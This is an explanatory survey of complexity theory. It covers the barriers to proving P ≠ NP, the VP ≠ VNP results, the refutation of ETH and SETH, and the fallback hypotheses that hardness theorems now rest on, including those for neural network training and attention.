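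By the early 1990s theorists could get around the oracle barrier by turning logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the product ab computes "a and b", 1 − a computes "not a", and a + b − ab computes "a or b". These formulas also accept other numbers. For a = 2 and b = 3, the last one gives −1, which means nothing in logic, but a checker can use such values to catch a dishonest prover. This is the main idea in the proof that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems whose yes-answers an untrusted prover can establish by answering a fast checker's random questions. Fortnow's *Open No More* mentions this proof as one that doesn't relativize. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson gave programs a stronger oracle that also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. Proofs like that of IP = PSPACE still work with these oracles, but P equals NP for some of them and not for others,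 so turning logic into arithmetic isn't enough to settle whether P equals NP either. This third barrier is called algebrization.

A proof of P ≠ NP has to get past all three. 新智元 reports that in June 2026 Fortnow advised starting with a proof that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicted that anyone who tried would fail at that too.

One promising route derives lower bounds from algorithms. Suppose small circuits could solve every problem in some large class. A program could then guess the right circuit and check it with a fast satisfiability algorithm. If this were fast enough, it would solve some problems faster than diagonalization allows, so the small circuits cannot exist. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) notes that the algorithm that refuted ETH already yields such a bound, which no earlier technique could reach. It proves, without any unproven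 assumption, that some problems that take exponential time even with an ideal solver for NP problems need more than a constant multiple of n gates. The class it applies to is probably much larger than NP, though, so the bound does not bear directly on P ≠ NP.

### VP ≠ VNP

In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an easier version of the question, in which programs may only add and multiply. It compares two ways of combining the entries of a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up every product of one entry from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign.

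A program can compute the determinant of an n-by-n table in about n³ steps because the plus and minus signs let most of the work cancel out. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when that worker can do that job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved that computing it is #P-complete.

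An algebraic circuit combines variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VP is the class of polynomial families that have polynomial degree and algebraic circuits of polynomial size. VNP also allows summing such a circuit's output over all 0-or-1 values of some extra variables. These variables act like certificates in NP, except that the results are added up instead of searched. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in VNP, so if it is not in VP, then VP ≠ VNP.

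For more than forty years, nobody had shown that computing the permanent of an m-by-m matrix needs more than about m² log m operations, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof that the number of operations needed grows faster than any polynomial in m, and OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. Both proofs have computer-checked versions.

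| Size of circuits for the permanent of an n-by-n table | Bound | At n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lower bound | 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) | about n^2.7 |
| OpenAI's lower bound | 2^(c·(log n)^(5/4)) | about n^2.1 |
| Best known circuits | about 2^(0.999994n) | about 2^999,994 |

The last column uses base-2 logarithms and sets the unspecified constant c to 1, so it shows only how slowly the lower bounds grow. Anthropic's bound is n to the power (log n)^(1/3). This exponent eventually passes every fixed number, which is enough for VP ≠ VNP, but it reaches 10 only when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound in the last row comes from *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* (2026), and its saving over 2ⁿ reaches a factor of two when n is about 167,000. The true complexity could lie anywhere in the huge range between the rows.

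Anthropic's proof splits into two cases and uses diagonalization in one of them, as Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thinks diagonalization gets both proofs past the natural proofs barrier because it targets a specially built function instead of a property that most functions share. He does not yet know how they avoid an algebraic version of the oracle barrier.

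P ≠ NP does not follow from VP ≠ VNP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary programs. A circuit for the permanent must be correct for every table of numbers, while a program that counts job assignments only has to handle zeros and ones. The program can also compare numbers, read their digits and branch on the results. So VP ≠ VNP doesn't even prove that #P-complete problems, such as computing exact SHAP scores for sigmoid networks, have no polynomial-time algorithm.

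According to Fortnow, the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits is that polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)² can't compute some #P functions. Proving this would be a major result, though a weaker one than proving that NP problems need large circuits. Even this weaker statement doesn't follow from VP ≠ VNP.

He also illustrates how differently the two kinds of circuit behave. Deciding whether a depth-two Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. The similar question for an algebraic circuit in VP is whether its polynomial is non-zero, and a program can answer it by plugging in random numbers. If a polynomial of degree d is non-zero and we choose each number at random from 100d possible values, the result is non-zero with probability at least 99%.

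A strong form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) stresses that nobody has proved the reverse.

### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was an open question as of 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. Nobody had published a proof in either direction.

Experts disagree about how long P ≠ NP will remain unproven. Fortnow wrote that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with every setting of its weights, and he sees no good approach to that. One reader replied that people could once have said the same about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians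 eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist in Kepler's time.

Aaronson had put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% when ETH was refuted and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. These small changes seem about right, since neither result bears directly on polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems. His view of how soon a proof of P ≠ NP would come changed much more. He had never expected a lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. After OpenAI proved one, he wrote on 25 November that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

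The speed of these results also produced rumours. On 28 November Basu and Sabin reported speculation that AI companies were holding back discoveries too dangerous to publish. Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the companies had unpublished results about cryptography, but much less sure what they were. Over the same weekend a rumour spread that Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly. On the Monday the company instead announced a quantum algorithm against a type of encryption that is not widely used. According to Quanta Magazine, an attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

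A fast factoring algorithm would not show that P = NP. Questions about factors have short certificates for both yes and no answers. If an NP-complete problem had that property, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. Factoring is therefore probably not NP-complete, and it could turn out to be easy while 3-SAT, Clique and the search for small circuits remain hard.

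## What happens to hardness results when an assumption is refuted

A conditional result is still a true theorem after someone refutes its assumption, but it no longer rules anything out. If a proof shows that a problem needs a certain amount of time assuming ETH, and ETH turns out to be false, a faster algorithm may or may not exist. The proof's reduction also remains valid, and theorists can often combine it with a weaker assumption to get nearly the same bound. They had to start doing this for hundreds of theorems in October 2026, when AI models refuted ETH and new algorithms refuted several related conjectures.

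### ETH and SETH

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in 2^(cn) steps, even with an extra polynomial factor. The hypothesis allows running times such as 1.3ⁿ but rules out 2^√n.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with up to k literals per clause, in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, where n is the number of variables. For example, if SETH holds, 2^(0.99n) steps are not enough for some clause length.

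Theorists wanted these hypotheses because P ≠ NP is too coarse for many questions. Pilipczuk (2017), in *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, gives the example of Hamiltonian Cycle, the problem of deciding whether a round trip can visit every vertex of a graph exactly once. Trying every order takes about n! steps, an older algorithm takes 2ⁿ, and the fastest he lists takes 1.657ⁿ. For 100 vertices, these are about 10¹⁵⁸, 10³⁰ and 10²² steps. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need only 1,024. P ≠ NP doesn't rule out such an algorithm, but ETH did.

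FPT ≠ W[1] is coarse in the same way. It implies that the exponent of n for Clique must grow with k, but allows growth as slow as √k. ETH implied that no algorithm solves Clique in f(k)·n^o(k) steps, where o(k) stands for anything that grows more slowly than k. The reductions from Clique to Hitting Set, and from Hitting Set to the smallest sufficient reason of a network, leave k unchanged, so ETH gave the same bound for finding explanations with k features. For 1,000 features and k = 9, nᵏ is 10²⁷, while n^√k is only 10⁹.

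SETH also gave lower bounds for problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, such as finding the fewest single-letter edits that turn one text into another. The standard method takes about n² steps for texts of length n, and SETH implied that no algorithm could do it in n^1.99 steps.

### The new algorithms for k-SAT

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that ETH is false. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Both companies produced formal proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, though OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva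 Kintali quickly posted simpler proofs, and a month later John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another.

For every fixed k, the algorithms solve k-SAT, and even count the solutions, in a polynomial times

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n tends to 0 as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c > 0. This refutes ETH, and because it works for every k, it refutes SETH too. But the fraction falls very slowly. The table uses base-2 logarithms.

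| Variables n | log log n / √log n |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 10⁶ | 0.97 |
| 10¹² | 0.84 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 0.49 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

With a million variables, the exponent is 97% of the exponent for exhaustive search, ignoring the constant factor hidden in the O notation.

Dias and Lima (2026) explain the main idea in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* with the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), which has five solutions. If the two clauses shared no variables, we could count the solutions of each separately and multiply the counts. To separate them, we replace x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number. We then score each clause with a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, multiply the two scores, and add up the products for all eight assignments, which gives 5 − 2T.

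At T = 0, this is the count we want. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits. The first clause has three solutions and x₃ must be 1, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is linear in T, its value and slope at T = 1 give the 5 at T = 0. For a large formula, the total has a higher degree in T, and the algorithm needs several values of T at which the formula nearly splits into many small parts. Most of the proof is about finding splits that keep the total running time below 2ⁿ. An appendix to OpenAI's paper gets the best bound with a different method, which combines small tables of numbers step by step.

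Neither method is useful in practice. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI's paper does, Dias and Lima calculated that if the hidden constant were 3, the bound would fall below 2ⁿ only for formulas with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables. The constant in the proof is far larger. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proven running time stays above 2ⁿ until the variables and clauses together number more than 2 to the power of a billion.

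An algorithm can run faster than its proven bound, so Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, looked at what this one does. He calculated from the OpenAI paper's parameter choices that the version with the best bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so this version tries every assignment on any formula that fits in a computer.

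### Theorems that never used ETH

Barceló and colleagues' hardness theorems for explanations and Adolfi and colleagues' theorems for circuits need only assumptions such as P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], not ETH. The new algorithms for 3-SAT take far more than polynomial time, so they don't contradict P ≠ NP. They take just as long to count solutions, so the #P-hardness of exact SHAP scores isn't affected either.

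The algorithms don't give faster tools for networks either, even in theory. For an MLP with 100 binary features and 50 hidden units, we could translate the question of whether it ever outputs 1 into 3-SAT, but encoding the arithmetic inside every unit would add thousands of variables. A slightly subexponential algorithm on that many variables is slower than running the network on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

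### FPT ≠ W[1] and the class M[1]

The refutation of ETH removed one reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class between FPT and W[1], so the refutation gives FPT = M[1] but leaves open whether FPT = W[1].

The standard problem for M[1] is a "miniature" version of 3-SAT. The input is a formula that we may pad with blanks to any length N, but it can have at most k·log₂ N variables, where k is the parameter. For N = 2²⁰, about a million, and k = 10, this allows 200 variables. Trying all assignments takes 2²⁰⁰ = N¹⁰ steps, or Nᵏ in general, so the problem is in XP. M[1] contains the problems that reduce to it, and theorists proved that

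FPT ⊆ M[1] ⊆ W[1].

Molter (2026) recalls in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* that FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to a version of ETH. That version rules out any subexponential algorithm for which we can compute how large n must be to achieve a given saving. The new algorithms refute this version of ETH, so M[1] = FPT.

We can write the running time for n variables as 2^(n/s(n)), where s(n) grows slowly without limit. With n = k·log₂ N, this equals N^(k/s(n)). If s(n) is at least k, the time is at most N. Otherwise, n is bounded by a function of k, and so is the time. In both cases the time is at most f(k)·N for some function f, which is the form required for FPT. But f(k) is enormous. Even if the hidden constant were 1, s(n) would reach 10 only at about n = 2²⁰⁵⁰⁰.

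Before October 2026, most theorists believed that M[1] was larger than FPT, which would have made W[1] larger too. M[1] is now known to equal FPT, but whether W[1] equals M[1] is still open. The new algorithms don't settle this, because there is no obvious way to encode Clique in the miniature version of 3-SAT. We can name k vertices of an N-vertex graph with about k·log₂ N variables, since each name takes log₂ N bits. But a clause that forbids an unjoined pair must cover every bit of both names, so it contains 2·log₂ N literals. Splitting these clauses into three-literal clauses would add far too many variables.

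### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

In 1990, nine years before ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker conjecture, which the new algorithms do not refute. Their Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) states that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability with clauses of unrestricted length in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where L is the input length.

To refute SH, an algorithm has to save a fixed power of the input length in the exponent, for example by reducing it from L to L^0.99. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by only about a factor of √log n, which is less than n^0.01 for large n. At n = 10⁸⁰, n^0.99 is about 1.6 × 10⁷⁹, while the exponent in the new bound is about 4.9 × 10⁷⁹ even if the hidden constant is 1.

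*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rebuild ETH-based results on the older conjecture SH. The paper proves that SH is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. Therefore, if a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses in total into an instance of size at most about sᵇ, SH implies that no algorithm solves the target problem in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps on instances of size N.

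The search for small circuits in a network gives an example with b = 2. We first translate a formula with m clauses into Clique:

1. Draw one vertex for each literal in each clause, which makes 3m vertices.
2. Join two vertices if they come from different clauses and their literals don't contradict each other.
3. Ask for a clique of m vertices. It contains one literal from each clause, and all of them can be true together, so it exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

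Adolfi and colleagues' reduction then builds a network with one neuron for every vertex and one for every edge. With 100 clauses, the graph has 300 vertices and up to 44,550 edges. In general, m clauses produce a network of at most about N = 4.5m² neurons, so the network can grow roughly as the square of the number of clauses.

Suppose a program could find a smallest sufficient circuit in 2^(N^0.49) steps. Since N^0.49 is about 2.1 × m^0.98, the program would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(2.1 × m^0.98) steps. For large m this is less than 2^(m^0.99), which contradicts SH. The same argument works for any exponent below 0.5. ETH would have ruled out slightly more, every running time of the form 2^o(√N). The loss is small, since at N = 10⁶, √N is 1,000 and N^0.49 is 871.

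There is a wide gap between this bound and the 2ᴺ steps it takes to try every circuit. The gap also existed under ETH, and a more compact reduction might narrow it.

The table compares the running times that the two hypotheses rule out for some standard problems. It leaves out polynomial factors, and the bounds under SH hold for every ε > 0.

| Problem | Size after reduction | Ruled out by ETH | Ruled out by SH |
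|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, n vertices | about s | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Vertex Cover, cover size k | about s | 2^o(k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |
| Hamiltonian Cycle on graphs without crossing edges | about s² | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Colouring with the fewest colours, treewidth t | about s | 2^o(t log t) | 2^(t^(1−ε)) |

The last row shows the weakness of SH. ETH would have ruled out an algorithm that takes 2ᵗ steps, but SH does not, because the small loss from ε outgrows any logarithmic factor and so hides the difference between an exponent of t and one of t·log t.

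Most of the exponents in Brunner and colleagues' table hardly change, which is a good reply to the *WIRED* headline they quote, saying that the breakthrough had made decades of computer science research "irrelevant". But the table's results now depend on SH, another unproven conjecture, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss what to assume if SH is refuted too. One option is to assume only that the exponent must be at least some fixed power of L, such as L^0.1.

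### Bounds from FPT ≠ W[1]

Molter asks how many ETH-based bounds follow from FPT ≠ W[1] instead. This assumption involves no particular exponent, but it can still imply such bounds. The method is to translate Clique into a problem whose parameter p is only about k·log₂ n, where k is the clique size and n is the number of vertices. If an algorithm solved that problem in 2^o(p) steps, we could solve Clique in FPT time by the same calculation as for M[1].

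For example, we can build a neural network that outputs 1 on some input exactly when a given graph with 1,024 vertices has a clique of five. It takes ten bits to name a vertex, so 50 binary features can name five vertices. For each two of the five names and each pair of vertices not joined by an edge, we write a clause with 20 literals that excludes this choice. We also exclude naming the same vertex twice. A single step unit can check a clause of any length, so the formula becomes an MLP with one hidden layer.

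In general, the network has about k·log₂ n features, and its size is polynomial in n. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a network with p features ever outputs 1, with a running time of 2^o(p) times a polynomial in the network's size. For large graphs, 2^o(p) would be at most n, which would give us an FPT algorithm for Clique. So if FPT ≠ W[1], no such algorithm exists, provided that we can compute how large p must be for the exponent to fall below any given fraction of p. The version of this bound for formulas with unlimited clause length goes back to a 2003 article by Liming Cai and David Juedes, which Molter includes in his survey of earlier results.

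The refutation of ETH doesn't carry over to network verification because the new algorithms work for each fixed clause length, but a hidden unit can take all the features as input.

A stronger conjecture about long clauses is also open. Marek Cygan and others proposed that if clauses can have any length, no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. If this is true, no general method can decide in 2^(0.99p) steps whether a network ever outputs 1, so exhaustive search over the inputs is close to the best possible.

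Molter adds seven new bounds. One is for Independent Set on graphs with small rank-width, the measure behind many of Ordyniak and colleagues' algorithms for tree ensembles. ETH implies that no algorithm solves this problem in 2^o(p²) steps for rank-width p, and Molter derives nearly the same bound from FPT ≠ W[1]. The exponent matches the ETH bound in six of the seven cases and is smaller by a logarithmic factor in the other, which concerns graph colouring.

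Like the bound for networks, all seven bounds rule out a faster algorithm only if we can compute the input size from which the algorithm achieves a given saving. This condition is mild, because the analysis of an algorithm normally provides such a size. But the method does not recover the bound for Clique itself, so it does not exclude an algorithm that takes n^√k steps.

### The k × k Clique Hypothesis

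Stefan Szeider proposed a new conjecture, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, to recover that bound. It concerns graphs whose vertices are arranged in a grid with k rows and k columns. The problem is to decide whether such a graph has a clique with one vertex from each row. There are kᵏ ways to choose the vertices, so exhaustive search takes about 2^(k·log k) steps. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^o(k·log k) steps.

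Molter reports that this hypothesis implies that Clique has no algorithm that runs in f(k)·n^o(k) time, and therefore that FPT ≠ W[1]. The proof follows the same steps as the one for ETH and three-colouring, but uses rows of the grid instead of vertices and choices within a row instead of colours.

It also restores the bound for explanations with k features, since the reductions from Clique keep k unchanged. An algorithm that finds smallest sufficient reasons in n^√k steps would refute the hypothesis.

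The new algorithms for k-SAT are not known to refute it. Translating the grid problem into formulas requires either clauses that get longer as k grows or too many extra variables. Szeider also considered applying OpenAI's table-combining method directly to the grid, but this helps only if few pairs of rows have any unjoined vertices between them.

The hypothesis is more precise than SH, but less evidence supports it. It concerns a single problem, and theorists adopted it largely because the latest algorithms don't solve that problem faster than the hypothesis allows. It could be refuted as soon as someone adapts those algorithms.

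### Sums, shortest paths and cliques

Three other conjectures fell that autumn along with ETH and SETH. Each concerned a problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm, and stated that a standard algorithm is essentially the best possible.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams' algorithm for 3SUM refuted the conjecture that the problem requires about n² steps. They also refuted the conjecture about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places. The standard method takes n³ steps, and theirs takes about n^2.9995.

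Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a previously unpublished note that its author wrote about two years earlier. The note's main reason for believing the 3SUM and APSP conjectures is that many people had tried and failed to beat the standard algorithms. Theorists knew of about 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, but the author regretted that nothing like the Cook–Levin theorem connected 3SUM to a whole class such as NP. The evidence for these conjectures was therefore thinner than the evidence for P ≠ NP, though most experts believed them.

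The third conjecture, the Hyperclique Hypothesis, is about hypergraphs, whose edges can contain more than two vertices. In a hypergraph with three-vertex edges, a hyperclique is a set of vertices in which every three form an edge. The hypothesis was that exhaustive search, which takes nᵏ steps to find a hyperclique of k vertices in a hypergraph of n vertices, is essentially optimal when all edges contain the same number of vertices, at least three. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) and *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) refuted it with proofs that came mainly from AI models.

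One reason for believing the hypothesis was a theorem that the usual approach to fast matrix multiplication cannot help with hypercliques. That approach writes a large sum as a shorter sum of simple products, and for hypercliques no shorter sum exists. But a sum can have no shorter form of this kind and still be easy to calculate. For example,

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) × (c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ)

has n² terms when we multiply it out, yet we can calculate it with 2n + 1 multiplications. The new algorithms use this freedom to multiply intermediate results in different orders for different parts of the sum.

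The refutation of ETH left this question open. A faster hyperclique algorithm gives a faster algorithm for Max-3-SAT, the problem of making as many clauses true as possible. A formula with n variables can have about n³ clauses, and every known translation of Max-3-SAT into 3-SAT adds at least one variable per clause. The new 3-SAT algorithms are far too slow for the resulting formulas, which can have about n³ variables or more.

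Theorists had conjectured that, for ordinary graphs, the 1985 matrix-multiplication method for Clique is essentially optimal. In November 2026 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted this conjecture too. According to Brunner and colleagues, the new algorithm does not affect the k × k Clique Hypothesis, because it improves only the constant in the exponent.

For the same reason, none of these results shows that FPT = W[1]. A faster algorithm for cliques of one fixed size also speeds up the search for larger cliques, because we can again treat small cliques as single vertices. But the exponent still grows in proportion to k. A proof that FPT = W[1] would need an algorithm whose exponent stays below one fixed number for all k.

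### Orthogonal Vectors

Proofs of SETH-based bounds for polynomial-time problems usually use Orthogonal Vectors as an intermediate problem. Given two lists of n vectors with 0/1 entries, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no position where both are 1. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps on vectors of length c·log n.

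Ryan Williams showed in 2005 that SETH implies this conjecture. His reduction divides the variables of a formula into two halves and lists all assignments to each half. Each assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 1 if that half of the assignment does not make the clause true. Take the formula

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d).

| Half of the assignment | Vector |
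|---|---|
| a and b true | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| c and d false | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| c and d true | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The first two vectors have no 1 in the same position, so together they make every clause true. The first and third both have a 1 in the last position because together they leave the last clause false.

For v variables, each list has 2^(v/2) vectors. An algorithm that solves Orthogonal Vectors in n^1.98 steps would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.99v) steps, and if it worked for every c, it would refute SETH. But the reduction does not work in the other direction. The new algorithms take advantage of the fact that lists built from a formula have a short description, the formula itself, which arbitrary lists may lack.

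Chukhin confirms that the conjecture was still open in November 2026. The best algorithm's running time has an exponent of 2 − 1/O(log c), so it saves less time as the vectors get longer. Chukhin also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that circuits of fixed depth need at least n^(2−ε) gates for somewhat longer vectors, but this result doesn't cover ordinary programs.

The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture now has less support, however. It followed from SETH and also from a conjecture about finding the k-vertex clique with the smallest total weight. Fischer notes that Alman and Vassilevska Williams' results give faster algorithms for the clique problem too. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture therefore rests mainly on the lack of a better algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors itself.

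### Training and attention

Two well-known theorems about machine learning assume SETH. The first concerns empirical risk minimization, which means choosing a model's parameters to minimize its error on the training data. In 2017 Arturs Backurs, Piotr Indyk and Ludwig Schmidt proved, assuming SETH, that several problems of this kind have no algorithm that finds highly accurate solutions in much less than quadratic time. They also proved a similar bound for computing the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the error changes with each parameter.

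The proof for gradients starts from Orthogonal Vectors. In a simplified version, each vector u in the first list becomes a training example with the label 1. Each vector v in the second list becomes a ReLU unit that computes max(0, 1 − u·v), where u·v is the number of positions in which both vectors have a 1. The unit outputs 1 if the vectors are orthogonal and 0 otherwise. If all the output weights start at 0 and the error measure is the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to a unit's output weight is −1/2 times the number of training examples orthogonal to v. So if any of these gradients is nonzero, the lists contain an orthogonal pair.

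With 100,000 examples and 100,000 hidden units, the obvious way to compute the gradient evaluates 10 billion unit outputs. A method that took (10¹⁰)^0.99 steps, and scaled the same way for all sizes, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture.

For support vector machines, a kind of classifier that compares data points by their similarity, the proof starts from a different problem, which is to decide whether two lists of binary vectors contain a pair that differs in fewer than t positions. We can reduce Orthogonal Vectors to this problem. If u and v have length d and contain i and j ones, then flipping every entry of v gives a vector that differs from u in d − i − j + 2(u·v) positions. For fixed i and j, this number is smallest when u and v are orthogonal. We can therefore group the vectors by their number of ones and search for a close pair in each of the at most (d + 1)² combinations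 of groups. So both parts of the 2017 theorem still hold if the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is true.

The second theorem is about attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a query vector and a key vector, each with d entries. When the model processes a token, it weights every token in the text in proportion to e^(q·k/d), where q is the query of the token being processed and k is the key of the token being weighted. Computing all the weights for a text of n tokens takes about n² steps, which makes long texts slow to process.

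Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that the time needed to compute attention depends on how large the entries of the vectors can be. They studied vectors of length about log n and allowed a small error in the output. An algorithm can compute attention in nearly linear time if the entries grow more slowly than √log n, but SETH implies that no algorithm can do so in n^(2−ε) steps if the entries can be as large as a constant times √log n.

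An example with n equal to a million shows where the threshold comes from. If all entries lie between −1 and 1, q·k/d does too, so every weight is between 0.37 and 2.7 before normalization. No token stands out much, and a simple polynomial can approximate the weights. If the entries can reach 3.7, a weight can be as large as a million, and a single matching token can outweigh all the others together. An algorithm then has to search for such matches to compute the output.

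The hardness proof encodes the search for an approximately closest pair of vectors. In 2018 Aviad Rubinstein proved that this search takes nearly quadratic time if SETH is true. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed that approximate closest pair has an algorithm that takes n^(2−ε) steps if and only if Orthogonal Vectors does. The bound for attention therefore also holds if we assume the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture instead of SETH.

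The nearly linear algorithm for small entries does not depend on any conjecture. If someone refutes the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, the lower bounds for attention and training will lose their remaining basis, but the refutation will not in itself provide a faster algorithm for either.
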